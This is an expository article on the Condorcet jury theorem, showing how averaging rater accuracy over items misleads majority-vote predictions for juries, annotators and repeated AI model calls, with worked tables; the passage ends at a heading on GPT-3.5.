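# Item-level and average rater competence in the Condorcet jury theorem

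## What the jury theorem says, and which probability it uses

The Condorcet jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. If the members judge independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, then the majority is more likely to be right than a single member. Its chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty. The Marquis de Condorcet published the result in 1785, but his work on the subject was forgotten until Duncan Black's book of 1958, according to *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983).

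Political philosophers now use the theorem and later results based on it to argue that democracies tend to decide well. In machine learning, the theorem helps explain why a vote among several weak classifiers can be more accurate than any of them alone. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) makes this connection. The same reasoning supports using panels of AI judges, and asking one AI model the same question many times and keeping the most common answer.

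All these uses need questions whose correct answer does not depend on the vote. An *item* is one such question, and a *rater* is anyone or anything that answers it, such as a juror, a paid annotator or an AI judge.

### The formula and the limit

Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, list Condorcet's assumptions. Raters choose independently of one another. Each has the same probability $p$ of being right. The group follows a simple majority. There are exactly two answers, one correct, and before the vote each is equally likely to be the correct one. For an odd number $n$ of raters, the probability that the majority is right, or *majority accuracy*, is then

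$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ raters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ large enough to form a majority. With three raters and $p=0.6$, all three are right with probability $0.6^3=0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.432$. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly better than the 0.6 for one rater alone.

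To see why the figure keeps rising, suppose that two more raters join a group of $n=2m+1$. They can change the verdict only if the first $n$ votes split as closely as possible. Where the correct side trails by one vote, both newcomers must be right to rescue it; where it leads by one, both must be wrong to overturn it. Shteingart and colleagues work out the balance of these two cases:

$$P_{n+2}-P_n=\binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}(2p-1).$$

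Every factor on the right is positive except possibly the last, which is positive when $p$ exceeds one half. In that case, each added pair of raters makes the majority more likely to be correct. Going from one rater to three at $p=0.6$ raises that probability by $0.6\times0.4\times0.2=0.048$, from 0.600 to 0.648.

The approach to certainty follows from the law of large numbers, under which the share of successes in many independent trials settles near the probability of success in each. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) illustrates this with a fair coin: 100 tosses might give 60 heads and 40 tails, but 1,000 tosses might give 530 and 470, which is proportionally much closer to even. With $p=0.6$, the share of correct votes settles near 60%. The majority is wrong only if that share falls below 50%, and a shortfall of ten points is very rare in a large group.

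How fast this happens depends on how far $p$ is from one half. At $p=0.8$, thirteen raters are enough to push the majority's probability of being correct past 0.99, according to Grofman and colleagues. At $p=0.51$, a group of 1,001 reaches only 0.737 in List and Goodin's calculations.

### The mirror image below one half

The formula does not require $p$ to exceed one half. If $p$ is below one half, the factor $2p-1$ is negative and each added pair of raters lowers the probability that the majority is right. The two cases are symmetric, because swapping "right" and "wrong" turns one into the other.

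| Number of raters | Majority accuracy, $p=0.6$ | Majority accuracy, $p=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

With 101 raters who are each right four times in ten, the majority is wrong roughly 98 times in 100. If each rater is right exactly half the time, the size of the group makes no difference.

Condorcet thought that if voters did worse than a coin flip, there had to be a reason, and he blamed prejudice. In a passage that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron quotes in Estlund, Waldron and colleagues' *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989), Condorcet warned that a very large assembly would contain so much ignorance and prejudice that on "a great number of questions" each voter's probability of being right would be below one half. On those questions, a larger assembly would be more likely to decide wrongly.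 One of his remedies was to let a popular assembly decide only matters of security, liberty and property, where he thought that direct personal interest could enlighten everybody. So Condorcet believed that the same people could be competent on one question and incompetent on another.

Jurors can have $p<1/2$ for reasons other than prejudice. Honest and careful jurors will also tend to err when a lying witness seems sincere, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). An AI model can also have a stable tendency towards a wrong answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that independent samples from one model, with the prompt and settings held fixed, satisfy the binomial formula exactly. If the model's probability of answering a given item correctly is below one half,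 drawing more samples makes the wrong verdict more likely, even though the votes are independent.

The vote count alone does not show whether a group's competence is above or below one half. Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, note that a 60–40 split fits a competence of 0.60 or 0.40 equally well.

### An average over raters and an average over items

Raters differ in skill and items differ in difficulty, so anyone who applies the theorem has to average the probability of a correct answer over raters, items, or both. The table below gives an invented example in which a large pool contains equal numbers of three types of rater. Each cell gives the probability that a rater of that type answers that item correctly.

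| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Mean over items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Type B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Type C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| **Mean over raters** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.75** |
| **Majority accuracy, 101 raters** | ≈1 | ≈1 | ≈1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | **0.80** |

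The mean at the foot of each item's column is that item's *item-level competence*, the probability that a rater drawn from the pool answers it correctly. The mean of these five means, 0.75, is the *average competence* over the set. An overall accuracy score, such as the percentage of test items that annotators get right, estimates average competence.

Averaging down a column, across raters on one item, is legitimate. On item 4, type C raters are usually wrong, but a rater drawn at random from the whole pool is right with probability 0.60. If the draws and the raters' answers to that item are independent, the formula applies with $p=0.60$. The formula is not exact for a fixed group of raters with unequal competence, but generalised theorems cover that case. Owen and colleagues proved that, as a group of independent voters grows, majority accuracy on a single choice tends to 1 if their mean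 competence is above one half and to 0 if it is below, however widely their competence varies.

In a small group, the majority can do worse than the average member even when mean competence is above one half. Three voters with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 have a mean of 0.52, but their majority is right only when at least one of the two weak voters is right, which happens with probability $1-0.72^2=0.4816$. Philip Boland found a condition in 1989 that rules such cases out. As Kanazawa (1998) restates it in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, the majority of a group of $n$ voters beats the average member whenever mean competence exceeds $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2n}$. This threshold is about 0.67 for three voters and 0.505 for a body of 100, such as the United States Senate. Kanazawa adds that, above the threshold, a group with unequal competences does at least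 as well as one with equal competences and the same mean.

Averaging along a row is a different operation, and none of these results permits putting its outcome into the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses a person's general competence as a weighted average of that person's competence under each possible set of facts:

$$P(R_i)=\sum_x P(R_i\mid x)\,P(x),$$

where $R_i$ is the event that person $i$ is right and $x$ stands for the facts of the case. If $x$ is simply the item, the left-hand side is rater $i$'s mean over items. It can be high while some of the terms $P(R_i\mid x)$ are well below one half.

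This happens on item 5, where every type of rater is more likely to be wrong than right, even though every type is right on more than two thirds of the whole set. With 101 raters and the average competence of 0.75, the formula predicts a less than one in a million chance of a wrong majority, but the actual chance on item 5 is about 98%. The formula needs the raters' probabilities of being right on item 5, which do not include their success on other items.

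A defender of the average might reply that if someone picks the item at random, each rater really is right with probability 0.75. That is true, but the votes then stop being independent. One rater's wrong answer raises the probability that the item is number 5 from 20% to 48%, and lowers the probability that the next rater is right from 75% to about 57%. (Franz Dietrich, a theorist of collective decisions, distinguishes a reading of the theorem with the question fixed from one with the question drawn at random.)

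With two possible answers, a *trick item* is one whose item-level competence is below one half, like item 5, whether or not anyone intended it to deceive. An *easy item* is one on which the right answer is the likeliest, so item 4 counts as easy although nearly half the pool gets it wrong. As the number of raters grows without bound, majority accuracy goes to 1 on each easy item and to 0 on each trick item. Over a set of items, it therefore approaches the *limit accuracy*, which is the share of easy items plus half the share of any items with competence of exactly one half. In the example, extra raters raise the overall score from 0.75 to the limit accuracy of 0.80, but they also make the majority almost certain to get item 5 wrong. The net effect of adding raters depends on the mix of easy and trick items.

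### More than two options

Where an item has three or more possible answers, the group usually adopts the one with the most votes, even if that is not a majority. Each voter's probability of choosing the correct answer then need not exceed one half. List and Goodin proved that the correct answer's chance of winning still tends to 1 as the group grows, provided that each voter is more likely to choose it than to choose any particular wrong answer. If each voter chooses the correct answer with probability 0.40 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct answer wins outright with probability 0.410 among 11 voters, 0.692 among 101 and 0.965 among 1,001.

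An item is a trick item when some wrong answer is more likely than the right one. An item with competence of 0.40 is easy if the errors are scattered across several wrong answers, but it is a trick item if half the pool gives the same wrong answer. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, even when it is measured for a single item.

Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, took 127 multiple-choice tests from about twenty years of undergraduate teaching and scored an imaginary student who always gave the class's most popular answer. The mean individual score was 0.617, and the imaginary student's was 0.866. The imaginary student beat the class mean on every test, which is substantial evidence that voting helps over a whole set of items. But Miller also found "tricky" questions, on which one appealing wrong option drew a very disproportionate share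 of the responses. When such a question appeared again in another semester, the answers clustered in the same way.

### From an accuracy score to a single question

People who collect votes seldom know item-level competence, so they tend to use an overall accuracy score in the theorem. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes an AI system that classifies speakers in recordings of city council meetings. It cites Condorcet's theorem to justify a majority vote among three versions of the classifier, using their overall accuracies of 0.847, 0.867 and 0.852 as the individual probabilities. The paper acknowledges that the three are not independent, because they share an underlying model. Their majority was right 87.7% of the time, which is better than any single version but below the 94% or so that independent voters with those accuracies would reach.

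*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a much larger shortfall. Nine AI judges were each right about 68% of the time, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. A model that treated them as independent and allowed for item difficulty predicted about 94%. The paper attributes only 6.8% of the gap to shared difficulty and most of it to correlated errors. However, its breakdown sorts items by how much the judges disagree, which doesn't distinguish items that all nine get wrong from items that all nine get right.

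Sasahara and colleagues warn against this use of scores because accuracy averaged over a benchmark is not the per-item probability in the formula. They say an estimate for a whole subject area should serve only as a rough reference value. The mistake is tempting because a probability of 0.75 in the formula gives a majority accuracy of 0.84 for three raters, 0.97 for eleven and almost 1 for a hundred. If raters are right 75% of the time, it then seems to follow that more raters will settle each question.

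## Why the theorem's two premises do not hold together

In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) sets out a reasonable-sounding argument for moving from an accuracy score of 75% to near-certainty about each question. The example is a court whose judges vote on whether to convict a defendant. The evidence may mislead them in a particular trial, but such trials are exceptions. Each judge is therefore right more often than wrong over criminal cases in general, so the judges count as competent. They are likely to agree because they have heard the same witnesses and discussed the case. But given the evidence and discussion they share, nothing else connects their secret votes, so the votes count as independent. If both premises hold, a large enough court should be almost infallible.

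This defence uses "probability" in two senses. The argument for competence concerns a trial drawn at random from a large class of trials. The argument for independence concerns one trial, with its particular evidence and discussion. Dietrich argues that each sense supports only the premise it is used to defend.

### With the item fixed

For Dietrich, a decision problem consists of a correct answer and the circumstances in which people look for it. The circumstances are all the influences that reach more than one voter. Some are evidence, such as fingerprints or a witness's report. Others have no bearing on the answer but may sway votes, such as the temperature of the courtroom, or birdsong that puts the judges in an optimistic mood. Causes that affect only one judge, such as a bad night's sleep, are not part of the decision problem.

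Fixing the circumstances makes independence plausible. Suppose that heat makes judges careless. If nobody knows the temperature, one judge's correct vote suggests that the room was cool, which raises the probability that the next judge is right too. If the temperature is known, the first vote no longer changes that probability. Dietrich relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, according to which events that do not influence one another become independent once their common causes are fixed.

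The principle does not cover voters who copy each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, describe a less obvious exception. Two agents each watch a different suspect, and the suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. Each agent predicts a meeting if their own suspect leaves, and no meeting otherwise. If the first agent predicts a meeting and there is none, the second suspect must have stayed at home, so the second agent was right. The agents have not communicated and have no influence in common, but fixing the correct answer makes their errors dependent. This can happen whenever the answer depends on facts that different raters observe separately.

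In most cases, then, independence is defensible on the fixed reading, but competence is a problem. Dietrich claims that an observer cannot tell when it holds, not that it usually fails. If the evidence points strongly to guilt, the observer can predict that nearly every judge will vote to convict. The judges' competence on this case is therefore close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if not. Checking the competence premise may be harder than deciding whether the defendant is guilty.

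### With the item drawn at random

Competence is much easier to defend for a case drawn at random from a natural class, such as all criminal trials. Most trials do not have misleading evidence, so most judges should be right more than half the time. The choice of class matters because the same judge may be competent over all trials but incompetent over trials in which witnesses lie convincingly.

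On the random reading, however, the circumstances vary from draw to draw, and every vote carries information about them. Dietrich imagines that the defendant is guilty but 99 of the first 100 voters vote not guilty. The evidence is then very probably misleading, so the remaining voter is probably wrong too. Under independence, the 99 votes would have no bearing on the last one. Dietrich considers this failure in one respect more serious than the one on the fixed reading, because the independence premise is known to be false, whereas nobody knows whether the competence premise is true on the fixed reading.

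The two readings also explain a long dispute about whether discussion before a vote destroys independence. John Rawls and several later writers held that it does, while Jeremy Waldron held that it does not, as long as people vote in isolation. On Dietrich's account, both are right. Discussion is a common cause of the votes, so it correlates them when the problem varies but leaves them independent when the problem, including the discussion, is fixed. Whether discussion helps then depends on competence. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2024) presents a later model, which suggests that discussion usually helps, partly because people who share their evidence are less prone to count a widely held piece of it many times. The model also has four kinds of exception.

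### Why more facts help one premise and harm the other

General competence, as already noted, is the weighted mean $\sum_x p_x\,P(x)$, where $p_x$ is the probability that a rater is right when the facts are $x$, here the same for every rater. Suppose that the facts include enough common causes to make the answers independent once $x$ is fixed. The probability that two raters are both right is then $\sum_x p_x^2\,P(x)$. Under full independence it would be the square of the mean. The difference between the two is

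$$\sum_x p_x^2\,P(x)-\Big(\sum_x p_x\,P(x)\Big)^2,$$

which is the variance of competence across the facts. It is zero only if competence is the same whatever the facts are. Any spread in difficulty makes the answers positively correlated when the item is drawn at random.

If competence is 0.8 on 75% of the items and 0.2 on the other 25%, average competence is $0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.2=0.65$. Two raters are both right on the same item with probability $0.75\times0.64+0.25\times0.04=0.49$, compared with $0.65^2=0.4225$ under independence. If the first rater gets an item wrong, the second is right with probability of about 0.46, which is worse than a coin toss and well below the average of 0.65.

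If each item is described only as "an item from this set", competence is 0.65, but the raters' votes remain correlated. A description full enough to remove the correlation also reveals that competence is 0.8 on some items and 0.2 on the others, so the premise that competence exceeds one half fails for a quarter of the items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence, and attributes it to the nature of realistic decision problems rather than to a logical contradiction between the premises. Both premises would hold if competence were 0.65 on every item.

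Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give an example in which the voters never speak to each other. Late in 2007, as American house prices start to fall, a government asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming. The economists use the same public data, which may make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret it with the same theories, including an assumption that the prices of certain credit default swaps are only weakly correlated. They may be good at economic forecasting in general and still nearly all be wrong about this recession. Asking more economists who rely on the same data and theories would not correct the mistake.

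### A theorem that allows for misleading facts

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace both premises. They require the raters' answers to be independent given the problem, which includes the correct answer and all the common causes. They also replace competence on every problem with a *tendency to competence*, which means that for every $\epsilon>0$, competence of $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ is at least as probable as competence of $\tfrac12-\epsilon$. For example, competence must be 0.6 at least as often as 0.4, and 0.9 at least as often as 0.1. All raters must be equally competent on any one problem, but their competence may differ between problems.

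Under these premises, the probability of a correct majority never falls as the group grows through odd sizes, and except in some degenerate cases it rises. It approaches the limit accuracy,

$$P\!\left(p_x>\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\,P\!\left(p_x=\tfrac12\right),$$

which is below 1 unless competence always exceeds one half. Large groups therefore do better than small ones and remain fallible.

Accuracy rises toward this limit as the group grows. Adding two raters to a group of $n=2m+1$ changes majority accuracy on one item by $\binom{n}{m}[p(1-p)]^{m+1}(2p-1)$. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ reverses the sign of this change but not its size, so the gain at $p=0.8$ offsets the loss at $p=0.2$. Under tendency to competence, every possible loss has an equal gain that is at least as frequent, so the average over all items cannot fall.

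In the set with competences of 0.8 and 0.2, the gains are three times as frequent as the losses. The last column shows the original formula's prediction from the average competence of 0.65.

| Number of raters | Items with $p=0.8$ (75%) | Items with $p=0.2$ (25%) | Whole set | Formula with $p=0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.698 | 0.718 |
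| 11 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.744 | 0.851 |
| 101 | ≈1 | ≈0 | 0.750 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 1 |

Going from one rater to three gains almost half of the ten percentage points available, and eleven raters come within one point of the limit. Adding more raters after that hardly affects the overall score. It mostly makes the majority more consistent, including on the quarter of items where the majority is consistently wrong.

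This set is an instance of a simpler theorem in *Independent Opinions?*, where competence is $p$ on every easy problem and $1-p$ on every hard one. Majority accuracy rises with group size if easy problems are more common, falls if hard ones are, and stays constant if the two are equally common. The wider theorem also covers sets with many levels of difficulty. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, competence is 1 on 10% of problems, 0.8 on 20%, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on 20%, 0.2 on 10% and 0 on 5%. A single rater is right on 57% of these problems and a very large group on 65%.

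Average competence above one half cannot replace the symmetry in the condition. If competence is 0.99 on half the problems and 0.49 on the rest, the average is 0.74, but the probability that the majority is correct approaches 0.5 as the number of raters grows.

In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) extend the result from yes-or-no questions to numerical estimates, such as guesses at the weight of an ox, with the median guess in place of the majority verdict. Competence here has two parts, the probability of not guessing too low and the probability of not guessing too high. If both tend to exceed one half in the sense just defined, and the guesses are independent once the shared influences are fixed, larger groups are at least as likely as smaller ones to have the true value as their median. As before, this likelihood does not approach certainty as the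 group grows unless people are competent in every situation.

### When all jurors see the same evidence

A jury is the clearest example of how shared evidence keeps a large group from certainty. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) consider an innocent person whose hair the wind has blown to a crime scene. Every juror hears about the same hair, so adding jurors adds no new evidence.

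In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. Each body of evidence has an ideal interpretation, the verdict that a perfect reasoner would reach from it without knowing the truth. Each juror has a better-than-even chance of reaching that verdict, independently of the others once the evidence is fixed. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority matches the ideal interpretation tends to 1. The probability that the majority is right tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because adding jurors corrects errors in reading the evidence but not errors in the evidence itself.

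This also limits how much confidence a verdict can justify. Let $r$ be the probability of guilt before the vote, and let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the probabilities that the evidence points the right way when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. After a unanimous vote to convict, the probability of guilt approaches

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-r}{r}\cdot\dfrac{1-q_0}{q_1}}$$

as the jury grows. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, that the evidence points the right way nine times in ten, and that each juror interprets it ideally with probability 0.6. A unanimous vote by ten jurors then makes guilt 89% probable, and no larger jury can take the figure above 90%. In Condorcet's model, ten unanimous jurors who are each right with probability 0.6 would already justify 98%. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means a probability above 95%, Dietrich and List's jury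 can never reach it by voting, even with ten million members.

The model allows for only one source of trick items because it assumes that jurors tend to interpret every body of evidence well. People can also go wrong together when the evidence is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of mathematicians voting on a conjecture. Logic settles the answer, but the majority may still be wrong if the conjecture looks false to most of them. Tendency to competence covers both kinds of error, since competence below one half affects the vote in the same way whether a stray hair or a tempting fallacy causes it. If jurors misread some of the evidence in the same way, the limit depends on how often the usual reading is correct, and the probability that the evidence is sound no longer determines it.

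### Could raters reverse their answers?

When there are two options, a person who notices being wrong more often than right can reverse every answer and be right more often than wrong, so an average below one half should not last. Dietrich uses this argument to defend competence on the random reading. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann use it to support the assumption that easy problems outnumber hard ones.

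The argument is a fairly good defence of average competence over a broad class, provided that people find out how they have done. They cannot always do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the political theorist Hélène Landemore on decisions whose correctness nobody ever learns for certain.

The argument does much less to remove individual trick items. A rater who is right on 65% of a set has no reason to reverse every answer, because that would reduce the score to 35%. The rater needs to recognise the trick items before answering them. Suppose that a warning sign appears on 80% of the trick items in the set above and on 20% of the easy ones. Flagged trick items then make up 20% of the whole set, and flagged easy items make up 15%. If all raters reverse their answers on flagged items, the limit rises from 0.75 to 0.80. If the sign appears on 30% of the easy items instead, flagged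 easy items outnumber flagged trick items, so reversing lowers the limit to 0.725. Raters therefore need feedback on the flagged items in particular, because a good overall record does not show whether reversing those answers helps. With three or more options, even a perfect warning sign is not enough, because knowing that the tempting answer is wrong does not identify the right one.

Applying the remedy to oneself also raises a philosophical puzzle. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish between learning that one's judgment is unreliable (it does not track the truth well) and learning that it is anti-reliable (it tends to be wrong). They argue that the two discoveries call for very different responses, and that there are limits to how mistaken people can reasonably think they are. For example, someone who became convinced that one of their answers was wrong would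 no longer believe it. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, takes them to hold that it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert, and disagrees, describing cases in which the belief makes real people more rational. An outsider does not face this puzzle, because they can reverse someone's answers without having believed them, but they need a record of how that person answered similar items and a way to tell which items are similar.

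### Could there be unlimited evidence?

Another reply is that extra raters may bring extra evidence. Dietrich and List accept that this would change the result. If each new juror gets a separate clue by seeing the crime scene from a new angle, the jury's evidence grows with its size, and the probability of a correct majority may approach 1, as Condorcet's theorem concludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as perhaps the only possible case for infallibility.

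The reply needs strong assumptions. Each rater must rely on their own evidence, which must favour the truth with probability above one half whatever the truth is. The supply of such evidence must be unlimited. Most importantly, the pieces of evidence must be independent given the correct answer, so that nothing else affects several of them at once.

Medical tests show how demanding this last condition is. In an example from *Independent Opinions?*, a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that has given a rare false negative. More doctors looking at the same result will not help. If the result was a chance laboratory error and each doctor runs a new test, the majority will soon be right. But the patient's physiology may interfere with every test of that type, a possibility the encyclopedia raises for virus tests. If this happens in one patient in twenty and makes the test wrong more often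 than right, the probability that the majority is right approaches a limit of at most 0.95 as more doctors run the test.

Hong and Page (2009), in *Interpreted and generated signals*, draw a related distinction between two kinds of signal. A generated signal is a noisy reading of the truth, such as a measurement. An interpreted signal is a prediction that someone makes by applying a way of thinking to some features of a case. They find that independence given the truth is a reasonable starting assumption for generated signals but an unlikely one for interpreted signals. Jurors, annotators and economic forecasters mostly produce interpreted signals, so the reply applies better to a laboratory that can repeat its experiments than to a panel reading one file.

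### How finely to describe an item

Adding facts to the description may secure independence, but Dietrich warns that adding as many as possible can leave almost nothing to chance. Once all the public evidence is fixed, the remaining differences between judges may be trivial, such as who slept well, and have little effect on the votes. A perfectly rational judge with no private evidence would vote the same way every time. Competence on each case is then close to 1 or 0, and the first vote predicts the others. The votes are still independent, but this is of little use because there are no scattered errors for a majority to cancel.

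Drawing raters from a pool restores some of the randomness. An item-level competence of 0.8 may mean that every rater would answer correctly eight times in ten, or that eight raters in ten would always answer correctly. The two cases give the same majority accuracy when raters are drawn independently from a large pool. They differ if the same people vote again, because in the second case a repeat vote adds no information. When one AI model answers the same question repeatedly, as in the votes that Sasahara and colleagues analyse, the randomness comes from the model's sampling.

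A workable rule is to hold fixed whatever the voters share and treat private influences as random. Suppose annotators classify a photograph that sometimes carries a misleading caption. Each is right with probability 0.9 without the caption and 0.3 with it. The caption appears half the time, so their average accuracy is 0.6. If a separate coin toss decides whether each annotator sees the caption, the caption is a private influence. The formula then applies with $p=0.6$, and a majority of 101 annotators is right with probability 0.979. If one toss decides for the whole group, the caption is part of the item, so there are two items, an easy one without the caption and a tricky one with it. Average accuracy is still 0.6, but the majority of 101 is right only about half the time.

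Dietrich and Spiekermann show that the replacement theorem does not require an observer to know which influences the raters share, if the observer regards the raters as interchangeable. This means that any given number of correct answers is equally likely to come from any set of raters of that size. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the answers then behave as if one level of competence had first been drawn at random and each rater had answered independently at that level. The level equals the share of correct answers in an indefinitely large group. If it tends to exceed one half, majorities in larger groups are again more reliable, up to the same kind of limit. Dietrich and Spiekermann's version generalises a theorem that Krishna Ladha published in 1993. The observer must still judge how often the shared influences would push most raters towards the wrong answer.

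## How majority accuracy changes when easy and trick items are mixed

Adding raters never lowers majority accuracy over a mixed set that satisfies tendency to competence, but many ordinary sets do not satisfy it. On some of them, the majority vote of a handful of raters is more accurate than one rater, but that of a hundred raters is less accurate than one.

### What two more raters add

The formula for adding two raters comes from the two close splits that they can reverse. On an item with competence $p$, the probability that a group of $n=2m+1$ is one vote short of a correct majority and two correct newcomers rescue it is

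$$\binom{2m+1}{m}p^{m}(1-p)^{m+1}\times p^{2}.$$

The probability that the correct side leads by one vote and two mistaken newcomers overturn it is

$$\binom{2m+1}{m+1}p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m}\times(1-p)^{2}.$$

The two binomial coefficients are equal. Subtracting the second expression from the first and taking out the common factors gives the formula used earlier:

$$P_{n+2}-P_n=\binom{2m+1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}(2p-1).$$

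The factor $p(1-p)$ controls how quickly the changes shrink. It is 0.25 when $p$ is one half but only 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9, and its exponent increases with the size of the group. At a competence of 0.9, the first three added pairs raise majority accuracy by 0.072, 0.019 and 0.006. At 0.4, they lower it by 0.048, 0.035 and 0.028. Five raters with a competence of 0.9 seldom split three to two, so two more votes seldom change the outcome. When competence is near one half, close splits remain common even in fairly large groups.

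Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves that a group of $2n$ raters is exactly as accurate as a group of $2n-1$ if a coin toss settles ties. We therefore need to compare only odd-sized groups.

### A set on which a crowd does worse than one rater

Suppose that competence is 0.9 on 70% of the items and 0.4 on the other 30%. Average competence is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.4=0.75$.

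| Number of raters | Easy items (70%) | Trick items (30%) | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.786 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.290 | 0.785 |
| 11 | ≈1 | 0.247 | 0.774 |
| 23 | ≈1 | 0.164 | 0.749 |
| 101 | ≈1 | 0.021 | 0.706 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.700 |

Going from one rater to three raises overall accuracy by $0.7\times0.072=0.050$ through the easy items and lowers it by $0.3\times0.048=0.014$ through the trick items. Going from five to seven raises it by only 0.004 and lowers it by 0.008. With five raters, the majority already gets almost every easy item right, so it has little left to gain, but it also gets nearly a third of the trick items right and can lose those. Accuracy therefore peaks at five raters. From 23 raters onwards, the majority is less accurate over the whole set than a single rater.

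For an average rater accuracy of 0.75, Condorcet's formula would predict a majority accuracy of 0.896 with five raters and nearly 1 with 101. On the mixed items, going from three raters to five adds only 0.003, so three already provide most of the available benefit.

### When accuracy rises, falls or does both

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, introduced a model of this kind for repeated calls to an AI model. A share $\alpha$ of the questions is easy, with competence $p_E$, and the rest are trick questions, with competence $p_T$. By the increment formula, the ratio of the gain on easy items to the loss on trick items, when two raters join a group of $2m+1$, is

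$$\frac{\alpha\,(2p_E-1)}{(1-\alpha)(1-2p_T)}\left[\frac{p_E(1-p_E)}{p_T(1-p_T)}\right]^{m+1}.$$

Accuracy rises when this ratio is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. In the 70/30 set, the ratio is 3.5 for the first added pair, 1.31 for the second and 0.49 for the third.

If $p_E+p_T>1$, easy items are further from one half than trick items are, so the bracket is less than 1 and the ratio shrinks as the group grows. Losses eventually outweigh gains. If $p_E+p_T<1$, the bracket is more than 1 and gains eventually outweigh losses. What happens at the start depends on whether the share of easy items exceeds a threshold,

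$$\alpha_0=\frac{p_T(1-p_T)(\tfrac12-p_T)}{p_E(1-p_E)(p_E-\tfrac12)+p_T(1-p_T)(\tfrac12-p_T)}.$$

This gives four patterns.

| | Easy share above $\alpha_0$ | Easy share below $\alpha_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p_E+p_T>1$ | Rises, then falls | Falls throughout |
| $p_E+p_T<1$ | Rises throughout | Falls, then rises |

In the 70/30 set, $\alpha_0$ is 0.4, so accuracy rises first. It falls first if competence is 0.6 on half the items and 0.1 on the rest. In that case, one rater scores 0.350 and a majority of three scores 0.338, but accuracy approaches 0.5 as the group grows. Someone who tried three raters and saw the score drop might wrongly conclude that a larger group would do even worse.

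*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* states a theorem on these patterns with the inequality on $\alpha$ reversed, in both the June 2024 preprint and the published NeurIPS version. As written, the theorem implies that accuracy rises throughout on the 70/30 set. The error comes from a step in the proof that treats $p_E(1-p_E)$ as larger than $p_T(1-p_T)$ when $p_E+p_T>1$, but it is smaller. The paper's own simulations agree with the condition given here. With 40% easy questions and competences of 0.85 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.48, and a single call did best. With the lower competence raised to 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.35, and three calls did best.

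The formula that Chen and colleagues give for the best number of votes is sound once the same inequality in its premise is reversed. Setting the ratio equal to 1 and solving for the group size gives

$$K^*=2\,\frac{\log\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_E-1}{1-2p_T}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_T(1-p_T)}{p_E(1-p_E)}}.$$

The best odd number of votes is the odd number nearest to $K^*$. For the 70/30 set, $K^*=2\log(9.33)/\log(2.67)\approx4.6$, so the best number is five, as in the table.

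The formula assumes that competence is the same on every easy item, and likewise on every trick item. Suppose half the easy items in the 70/30 set are at 1.0 and half at 0.8, so their mean is still 0.9. The best number of votes then rises from five to seven, because accuracy on the 0.8 items keeps improving for longer as votes are added. Using five votes instead of seven matters little here, since both score 0.775 on this set to three decimal places.

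### Repeated answers from GPT-3.5

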